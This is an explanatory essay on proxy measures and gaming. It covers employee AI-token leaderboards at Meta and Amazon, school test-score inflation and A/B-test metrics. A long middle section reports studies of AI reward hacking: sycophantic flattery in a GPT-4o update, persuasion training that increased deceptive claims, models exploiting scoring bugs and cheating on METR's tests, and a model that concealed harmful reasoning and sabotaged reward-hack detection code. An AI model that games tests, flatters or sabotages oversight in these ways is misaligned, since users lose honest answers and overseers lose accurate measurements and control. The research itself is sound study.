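An employee at Meta built a leaderboard of the company's 250 heaviest AI users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the more than 85,000 employees it tracked had used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) running for hours to raise their totals.

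Gergely estimated in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that all the tokens would cost $900 million at list prices, or perhaps over $100 million after discounts. At the $5 price, they would cost about $300 million. Engineers told Gergely that people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work, but nobody has published a count of the wasted tokens.

The leaderboard closed in April, within days of a report about it in The Information, a technology news site. Accounts of the reason differ:

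- The closing message on the board blamed the sharing of its data outside the company.
- Meta told Munis that the employee had taken the board down voluntarily and that the company had not asked for this.
- Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash on social media, and suggested that the company might have realised how much waste it encouraged.

The Miami Herald dates the closure to the end of May, the same week as Amazon's closure, but Munis had already reported it on 9 April.

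One long-serving Meta engineer offered Gergely another theory, that Meta wanted more AI use because it would produce more records of engineers at work, which the company could use to train its next coding model. If so, the token count was close to the target, and the extra use was partly what Meta wanted. The engineer only suspected this, but it shows why people need to know the target before they call extra use gaming.

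The Financial Times reported in May that Amazon staff used an internal tool called MeshClaw to run AI agents on needless tasks. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track tokens on internal leaderboards. Officially the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at them, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Ridgway had described the same reaction to figures collected only for information.

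Amazon scrapped Kirorank, an employee-built leaderboard named after the company's coding tool, Kiro. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that its creators had meant well but that it had led people to inflate their token use and had raised Amazon's costs (Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*). The company said in a statement that the board was "not a formal or approved tool" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees*). The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, dates the closure to 29 May and says that Amazon replaced the ranking with "normalized deployments", which measures the AI-assisted code that ships.

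In guidance sent to its engineers in September and published in October, Amazon called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of a team, but still allowed managers to use them with care. It set no cap on tokens, and told engineers that finding AI unhelpful for a task was "a finding, not a failing" (The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*). Marc Brooker, an Amazon vice president, said the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software (Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*). This measure is closer to what customers want, but a team could still improve its figures by splitting one launch into three.

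Pressure to use AI also came from sources other than unofficial leaderboards. A fairly new Microsoft engineer told Gergely that, to avoid standing out for using too little AI, they asked a model questions the documentation already answered and had it build features they planned to throw away. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $170 across two tools, and let them look up their colleagues' spending. Many aimed to spend slightly more than average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if the company never changes the minimum.

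### The case for counting tokens

People often avoid a new tool even when it would help them, because learning it takes time. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing unhealthy but argued that most people won't change how they work without an incentive (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who went further and told the Wall Street Journal that everyone should be tokenmaxxing. It also quotes the investor Michael Burry, who called the practice "management-mandated overconsumption".

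Shopify, an online shopping company, is the best example in defence of leaderboards for AI use. It built one in 2025, when many developers were still only experimenting with AI tools, and Gergely thinks it encouraged them to try more. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with their tokens, so waste would have been embarrassing. When someone's spending suddenly rose, the company cut off their access until they confirmed it was deliberate. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar found it more useful to look for people with a high cost per token, because they were often doing in-depth work.

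This account comes mainly from the executive who ran the scheme, and Shopify did not compare the results with those of developers who had no leaderboard. Still, the argument for using a leaderboard early on is sound. When a company wants people to try a tool, whether they have used it at all is close to the target. Once they have tried it, the company wants better work, and higher token use is weak evidence of that.

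Employees' responses also depend on the form of the target. A developer can meet a goal of using AI every week with one request a week, and gains little by making more. A ranking by usage continues to reward extra requests, because somebody can always use more than the current leader.

### More code activity than finished software

Token counts measure input, so a company might prefer to count the code produced. Two 2026 studies suggest that this count can also overstate gains in delivered software. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) rose to 2.09 times their baseline with AI assistance, while delivered output grew less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

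If both increases applied to the same team, it would do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release would involve more than twice as much coding as before. A manager who judged AI by coding activity would expect far more finished software than the team delivered.

Neither study demonstrates gaming. Developers may have written more code in good faith and then had to wait for colleagues to review and test it. They may also have tried more ideas that weren't worth releasing, or divided their work into smaller changes. To demonstrate gaming, researchers would have to show that the gap between activity and output grew more where managers rewarded activity than where they didn't.

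### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation is harder to observe than a fake bank account, because two employees can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a call centre manager has to choose between a script that shortens calls and training that helps staff solve more problems. The manager may choose the script only to earn a bonus for short calls. It is surrogation if the manager believes that shorter calls are better service and would choose the script even without the bonus.

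In two experiments reported in *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that managers were less likely to treat a measure as the strategy itself when their pay depended on several measures of a company's strategy rather than one. This favours using multiple measures, but it doesn't resolve Ridgway's objection that staff must guess how to trade them off.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, tested whether involving managers in choosing a strategy reduces surrogation. Managers who selected the strategy were less prone to it. One likely reason is that people have to think about a strategy's purpose before they can choose it, whereas someone given only a list of measures can do the job without thinking about that purpose.

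Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but a later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it. Its results also support the idea that thinking only about the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the goal in mind. Removing a bonus may therefore leave some of the problem in place, as may assuring employees, as Amazon did, that a number won't count in performance reviews.

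Experiments like these can separate the effects of pay, choice and measurement, which are usually hard to tell apart in a real company. They are good evidence that each can affect surrogation, but they can't show how much of a particular company's trouble comes from surrogation. At Wells Fargo, probably little of it did. A banker who forged a signature knew that the customer had not asked for the account, and senior staff had questioned the value of extra accounts in writing. Giving these people more measures, or a say in the strategy, would not have removed their fear of missing the sales goal.

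## How do AI models exploit misspecified rewards?

Unlike the bankers at Wells Fargo, who knew they were cheating, an AI system can game its reward without knowing it. Training makes any high-scoring action more likely, whether or not the developers intended it. Recent language models are a less clear case, because they can often describe what the developers wanted and still do something else.

### Three kinds of flawed reward

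Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of how agents exploit flawed rewards. They trained agents in four simulations to control cars on a motorway, set social distancing rules in a pandemic, give insulin to a patient with diabetes or play an Atari game. For each simulation they wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended goal. They then trained agents on a total of nine flawed versions of these rewards and measured how the agents scored on the true ones. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

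The flawed rewards were of three types:

- A *misweighted* reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions. A traffic controller should keep journeys short and avoid hard acceleration, for example, but the penalty for acceleration is too small.
- A *mis-defined* reward uses the wrong quantity to represent the right idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. Pan and colleagues call this type "ontological".
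- A reward that is *too narrow* covers only part of the system. A city that monitors speeds only on its main roads may push the congestion into side streets.

An agent controlling cars joining a motorway from a slip road was rewarded for average speed, as a substitute for journey time. Smaller networks learned to join while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger networks learned to exploit the reward by stopping on the slip road and staying there. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If it stays where it is and the others drive at 90 km/h, the average is about 86 km/h, even though the waiting car makes no progress.

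Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable mainly by using larger networks. With five of the nine flawed rewards, the more capable agents earned less of the true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden, because the agent switched to a different strategy, as it did on the slip road. A developer who measured the true reward for several small agents and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop.

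The researchers chose the rewards, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. The count also depends on what "more capable" means. In the Atari game, training the agent for longer on one of the four apparently harmless rewards first raised the true reward, then lowered it.

The insulin simulation raises a different doubt, because whether a reward is misspecified depends on whose goal it is supposed to represent. The flawed reward counted only the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including emergency hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient who can't afford insulin would consider this a failure, but one with good insurance might consider it a success.

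In most of the simulations, the flawed reward was positively correlated with the true one, even where training on the flawed reward did harm. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start, but it was often still high, so it was a poor warning sign of harm.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could pick out the bad agents without access to the true reward. The program compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable, and flagged large differences. They tried several ways of measuring the difference on five sets of agents. Each reported method scored below 60% on at least one set, where 50% is no better than chance. The method that scored highest on the pandemic simulation (88%) scored only 57% on one of the traffic sets. Each set contained between 10 and 23 agents, so even the good scores are uncertain.

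### Approval as a reward

Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards on purpose, but OpenAI introduced one by accident in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can use these ratings to measure customer satisfaction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used the ratings as an additional training reward.

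The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are a reasonable proxy for good answers, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like to hear that they are right. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the clicks and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Invented scores show how this could happen:

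| | Main reward | Clicks | Total if clicks count for 10% | Total if clicks count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Flattering answer | 7 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

The flattering answer earns a higher total reward than the balanced one when clicks count for more than 25% of the total. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither reward has changed and the main one still favours the balanced answer.

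The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report comparing versions trained with and without the clicks. The clicks probably contributed to the flattery, but outsiders can't tell how much.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

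| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions, covering subjects such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| A/B test, comparing the new version with the old among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

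The A/B test was the least likely to expose the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether its answers are better or only more flattering. Kohavi and colleagues' advice from Bing applies here, because it is easy to think of ways to win a thumbs-up that are plainly bad for the user.

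The fixed test questions did not depend on the clicks, but they didn't cover sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. The expert testers were uneasy about the update but had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their concerns and good metrics, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

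The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour. That night, to limit the damage, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Users usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may be delighted that day and regret the plan a year later. Bing's short-term revenue figures had the same weakness.

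Other distortions are too odd for anyone to plan a test for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, retells OpenAI's account of one in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train new models, which also mentioned creatures too often. A faulty reward can therefore affect models that were never trained on it directly.

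### Training for sales, votes and attention

A company may want its model to persuade people to do something. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two openly available language models for this purpose, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters.

In the sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for a real product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the pitches and each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most of them chose. In a variant they call *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They ran the same experiment with candidates' election statements and with social media posts about news stories.

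The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the customers saw only the pitches and could not check claims against the product descriptions. After training, one model's pitch for a watch case promoted its soft silicone, although the description did not mention silicone.

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The table gives matched results for text feedback. GPT-4o identified the false or misleading texts.

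| Task and model | Choices won against the original model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

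The 188.6% increase amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. The increase for Llama's sales pitches is about three in every thousand. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, which doesn't fit the idea that the model gained sales by deceiving people. Training on approval usually made false claims more common in this experiment, but El and Zou did not test whether the false claims won the approval.

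El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. So the simulated customers predicted people's first impressions well. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer might receive the watch case, find that it isn't silicone and send it back, so the shop's return rate could reveal a deception that had increased its sales. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise made-up claims.

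The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, the simulated people still chose the trained models more often. On average, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

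### Wrong answers that pass the check

Developers can avoid relying on anyone's approval by using a program to check the answers. These programs make mistakes too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks.)

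In one reported example, a model was supposed to work out a general rule from a set of labelled examples. Trained models often just listed the label of each example instead. The program that checked the answers accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

Let p be the share of answers that pass the check, which is also the average reward, and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p × (1 − q). Over a small step of training, this share falls if:

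p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

The left side is the loss from a larger share of passing answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing. Suppose half the answers pass and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. After more training, 52% pass, which raises the average reward, but a quarter of those are wrong, so only 39% of all answers are correct.

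Moya and colleagues identify two influences on whether wrong answers make up a growing share of those that pass the checker. The first, which they call "hack bias", arises because the checker rewards a wrong answer that passes as much as a correct one. The more often the model gives such answers, the more strongly training reinforces them. The second is what the model learns from its correct answers. For instance, learning to use the format the checker expects could help correct answers pass but help wrong ones even more. What the model learns may also favour correct answers strongly enough to outweigh the hack bias, so the share of wrong answers among those that pass does not always grow.

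This analysis treats training as a smooth process without random variation. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, so the effect isn't confined to the equations. The checker gives both kinds of answer the same mark, so developers can't tell from the reward alone how much of a rise is real improvement.

### Rubrics and a model that stopped answering

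Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, a developer might use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking an answer, such as whether a legal opinion cites a relevant case and states a conclusion. A person, a program or another AI model can do the marking. Wang and colleagues group rubrics with reward models and AI judges, and expect models to exploit the marker's blind spots and conceal errors in all three cases.

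A rubric states what the developer wants more explicitly than a single score does, but each criterion is still a proxy. For example, an answer can cite a relevant case without applying it to the facts. The multitask model also suggests that effort will shift away from anything the rubric leaves out.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested something like a very crude rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family to answer legal questions, and rewarded it for three things: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the answer was right. They then gave the model 320 yes-or-no questions that it had not seen in training:

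| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong | 128 | 12 |
| No usable answer | 32 | 285 |

The model's answers grew from an average of 107 words to 193 and contained far more citations and legal terms, but they rarely included a yes or no. Accuracy fell from 50% to about 7%.

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as learning not to commit to an answer, but they can't rule out the simpler explanation that many responses were cut off before giving one. Each response had to fit within 256 tokens, with the yes or no on the last line. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. In the second half of training, responses averaged about 250 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before the last line. Running the trained model again with a higher token limit would show which explanation is right.

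They also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to this reward. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because a long essay that ends in "yes" scores as well as the same essay without the "yes". The reward neither favoured nor discouraged leaving out the answer.

How bad this was depends on what the user needs. Sahoo and Shenk also scored the models by giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, the average fell only from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after. The untrained model was barely more accurate than a coin toss, so its answers were of little use to someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A user who simply needs an answer, however, lost almost all the benefit of using the model.

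The researchers considered a check on whether a citation's volume, year and page number are plausible. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses passed. A plausible citation can still refer to a case that doesn't exist, so only a search of a legal database would find the invented cases.

### Models that can recognise cheating

The legal model could have lost its answers without anything like a plan, but cheating by larger models is harder to explain this way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring program or interfered with the task's set-up instead of solving the problem.

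The models also seemed to know that this was not what the user wanted, and they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. This rules out the simplest explanation, that they had misunderstood the task. But they may not have chosen to disobey in the way a person would. Training may have rewarded a model for disapproving of cheating in conversation and for passing tests in coding, without requiring its coding to match what it said.

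Telling models that cheating is unwanted may not help much if they already know it. MIRI reproduces a comparison in which reward hacking occurred 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be chance if there were few attempts, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

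A post on OpenAI's alignment research blog calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Without special prompting, versions of several leading models saved at different points in training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. The post's evidence includes the developers' safety reports on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

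OpenAI's definition covers both a model that treats the grader's approval as its goal and one that pursues approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The two models could produce identical answers, much as an employee who mistakes a measure for the goal (surrogation) can look the same as one chasing a bonus. The two models might behave differently once nobody is grading them.

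A model that reasons about its grader might also be easier to catch than one that doesn't, as long as people can read the reasoning. The legal model's developers had no such reasoning to read.

### When cheating spoils the test

The cases so far concern training rewards, but models can also cheat on tests of their capabilities. METR encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

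METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. To estimate Sol's time horizon, METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) found cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up for running AI agents. It then had to decide how to count the attempts in which Sol had cheated. Suppose an imaginary model makes 10 attempts at long tasks. It solves 3 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails at 3. The table shows its success rate under each rule, beside the figures for Sol that the magazine R&D World reports:

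| Treatment of cheating | Imaginary model's success rate | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 out of 10, or 30% | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 out of 6, or 50% | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 out of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and by that rule Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. This fairly measures what a user would get, but it may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting cheating as success may instead overstate what Sol can do. It gives a figure of almost seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results.

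Excluding the cheating removed the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. The uncertainty range for the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected, because any it missed would count as success. METR could read Sol's unedited reasoning, which may have made cheating easier to spot. The rate of detected cheating therefore depends on both how often a model cheats and how well its testers look for it.

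OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because it drew on sensitive information. They allowed a conclusion unflattering to the company, but readers can't tell whether they asked for changes elsewhere.

Underestimating a model's time horizon could make a dangerous model look safe, and overestimating it could make a model look more capable than it is. Sol's cheating left its testers without an accurate measure just when they needed one, much as the false contact details did at Wells Fargo.

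### From cheating to other behaviour

A developer might accept some cheating on coding tasks if the cheating stayed confined to those tasks. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) tested whether it does. The researchers took a pre-trained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing tasks where they knew cheating was possible.

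The model learned to cheat on its programming tasks, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour, although the tasks had not rewarded it for misbehaving in these other ways. It cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios and reasoned privately about harmful goals while presenting itself as well behaved. When the researchers had it work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

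Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed the problem. The model then behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it used tools to carry out tasks.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. In some versions the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help them find faults in the tasks. They call this *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared, so cheating alone can't explain why the misbehaviour spread. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission to cheat broke this association.

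The cheating itself is still harmful with inoculation prompting, because a customer who asks for working software gets a program that only appears to pass its tests. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread but not how often it does in ordinary training.

Anthropic has since faced severe misbehaviour outside an experiment of this kind. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this serious. It has added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by breaking the rules. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but says reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

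Such behaviour can also have causes other than faulty rewards. In another investigation, Anthropic asked why some of its models had behaved badly in a test where they acted as agents with tools. It considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that most of it came from the pre-trained model and that later training had failed to remove it. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tool use.

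Both explanations predict the same bad behaviour in the finished model, so a developer can't identify the cause from that model alone. Comparing it with versions saved before and during reinforcement learning gives better evidence. In the 2025 experiment, the misbehaviour appeared as the model learned to cheat, which is much stronger evidence that the reward caused it than a bad test result after release would be.

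## How can an independent measure show that a proxy has stopped tracking its target?

When a proxy rises, people can't tell from the proxy alone whether the target has risen too. They can check with an *audit measure*, a second measure of the target that is kept out of the incentive or the training signal, so nobody gains by raising it.

Suppose a call centre pays a bonus for short calls, and the average call falls from six minutes to four. The manager could ring 500 randomly chosen customers a week after their calls and ask whether their problem is solved. If the share who say yes rises from 70% to 78%, the handlers have probably got better at finding answers. If it drops to 60%, the bonus is rewarding something other than solving customers' problems. The survey has to start before the bonus does, so that the manager has an earlier figure for comparison. The handlers must also be unable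 to influence the survey, unlike the Wells Fargo staff, who influenced theirs by replacing customers' contact details.

An audit measure only needs to cover a sample, so a slow and expensive one can still be practical. It is also a proxy, because customers answering a survey, for example, may forget what happened or give a polite answer. When the audit and the original measure diverge, someone has to work out which of them has stopped tracking the target.

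### Rewarded and unrewarded school tests

In the 1990s several American states began to reward or penalise schools according to pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government ran its own test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carried no rewards. NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, each of whom answers only some of the questions, and no school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

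Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two kinds of test in Kentucky for RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test, known as KIRIS, rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. NAEP reading scores fell slightly over the same period, according to Education Week (2008), and Koretz told the newspaper that "the gains in the state test were bogus". In mathematics, pupils' gains on NAEP were about a quarter as large as their gains on KIRIS. Other states made similar NAEP gains, according to a summary of the study on the bookselling site nejlevnejsi-knihy.cz, so even the NAEP gains may have had little to do with Kentucky's rewards.

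Klein, Hamilton and colleagues made the same comparison for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). TAAS scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. The researchers expressed gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are, to compare tests with different scales.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on NAEP, depending on the group of pupils, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on TAAS. A gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil to about the 56th percentile of the earlier scores, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th. The NAEP gain was close to the national one. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Texas schools may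 well have improved in mathematics, but their scores still rose much more on TAAS than on NAEP.

The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. An official who saw only the state test, TAAS, would have concluded that Texas was closing the gap. Part of the difference may have arisen because TAAS was too easy for some pupils, who couldn't score any higher however much they improved.

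Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, in science and mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on these tests, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53. But a school's average on TAAS was almost unrelated to its averages on the other tests, although those averages correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88). This would happen if some schools prepared their pupils for TAAS much more than others, since preparation would raise scores across a school without changing how its pupils ranked against each other. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

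### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that pupils will naturally improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a more general one. Suppose a mathematics course has ten topics. The state test covers six of them, and the national test covers all ten equally. Teachers move time from the other four topics to those six, so pupils' scores rise by 5 points on each of the six and fall by 5 on each of the four. The average score then rises by 5 points on the state test but by only 1 on the national test.

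Both tests are accurate, and nobody has cheated. The 5-point gain is real if the state wants pupils to learn only those six topics, but the 1-point gain is the better measure if the state tells parents that their children have become better at mathematics. The disagreement is partly about what the target should be, so more data can't fully resolve it.

Koretz replied to the objection in another Education Week article (2008) that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still give inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that people assume the scores represent. He pointed out that some of the worst inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, whose test, KIRIS, followed the state's own standards. KIRIS was also designed partly to reflect NAEP's frameworks, so different content is a less convincing explanation there than in Texas, where Klein and colleagues had not compared the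 content of TAAS and NAEP in detail.

Koretz's other explanation was that teachers can predict much of a test's content and format. Texas published the TAAS questions each year, and the next year's questions looked very similar. Pupils could therefore practise a particular type of question without learning much that would help them elsewhere. Researchers could check this by comparing questions on the same topic in both tests. If pupils can subtract fractions in the state test's format but not in NAEP's, differences in coverage can't explain the gap.

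Comparisons of pass rates can mislead even when two tests measure the same thing. In *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn that the choice of pass mark or score scale often distorts these comparisons. Suppose pupils improve by 0.2 standard deviations on both tests. If 50% passed the first test and 90% passed the second before the improvement, 58% and 93% now pass. The pass rate rises by 8 percentage points on the first test but only 3 on the second, although pupils improved equally on both.

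The results also depend on who takes the audit test. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but schools could have produced the rise by excluding more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked the NAEP gain by comparing the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state test, which was the rewarded measure, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

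### Why correlation across users is not enough

A state can't easily rerun its school policy, but an online business can run hundreds of randomised experiments and measure how each change affected both the proxy and the target. Experiments are useful here because the two can be correlated without one causing the other, as with the shop's loyalty cards.

Imagine a streaming service that wants subscribers to stay and uses clicks as a proxy. Subscribers who click more are also more likely to stay, because people who enjoy the service do both. The service then tests four changes:

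| Change | Effect on clicks | Effect on subscribers who stay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +4% | +0.4 |
| Misleading headlines | +6% | −0.2 |
| Faster pages | +1% | +0.3 |
| Videos that start automatically | +5% | 0 |

Heavy clickers may remain the most loyal subscribers under all of these changes. But if the service can launch only one change and chooses it by clicks, it will choose the misleading headlines and lose subscribers. The correlation across users shows which people stay, but the service can't use it to work out which changes make people stay.

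Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, also use clickbait headlines as an example, and describe how chance differences between test groups can mislead. Random assignment usually puts slightly more of the keen users in one group than the other. That group will click more and stay longer whatever the tested change does, so the estimated effects on clicks and loyalty can rise together even when the true effects are unrelated. In their simulation's default settings, with a million users in each group, this chance imbalance contributes as much to the covariance between the two estimated effects as the true effects do. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the problem.

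### Judging a metric by past experiments

A company can't wait years for the result of every experiment, so it has to forecast long-term effects from early data. Susan Athey and colleagues (2019) proposed a *surrogate index*, which combines several short-term measures into one forecast. For example, an analyst could use data on past subscribers to fit a formula that predicts from their first month of clicks, viewing and complaints whether they stayed for a year, then apply it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' average forecasts is the estimated long-term effect.

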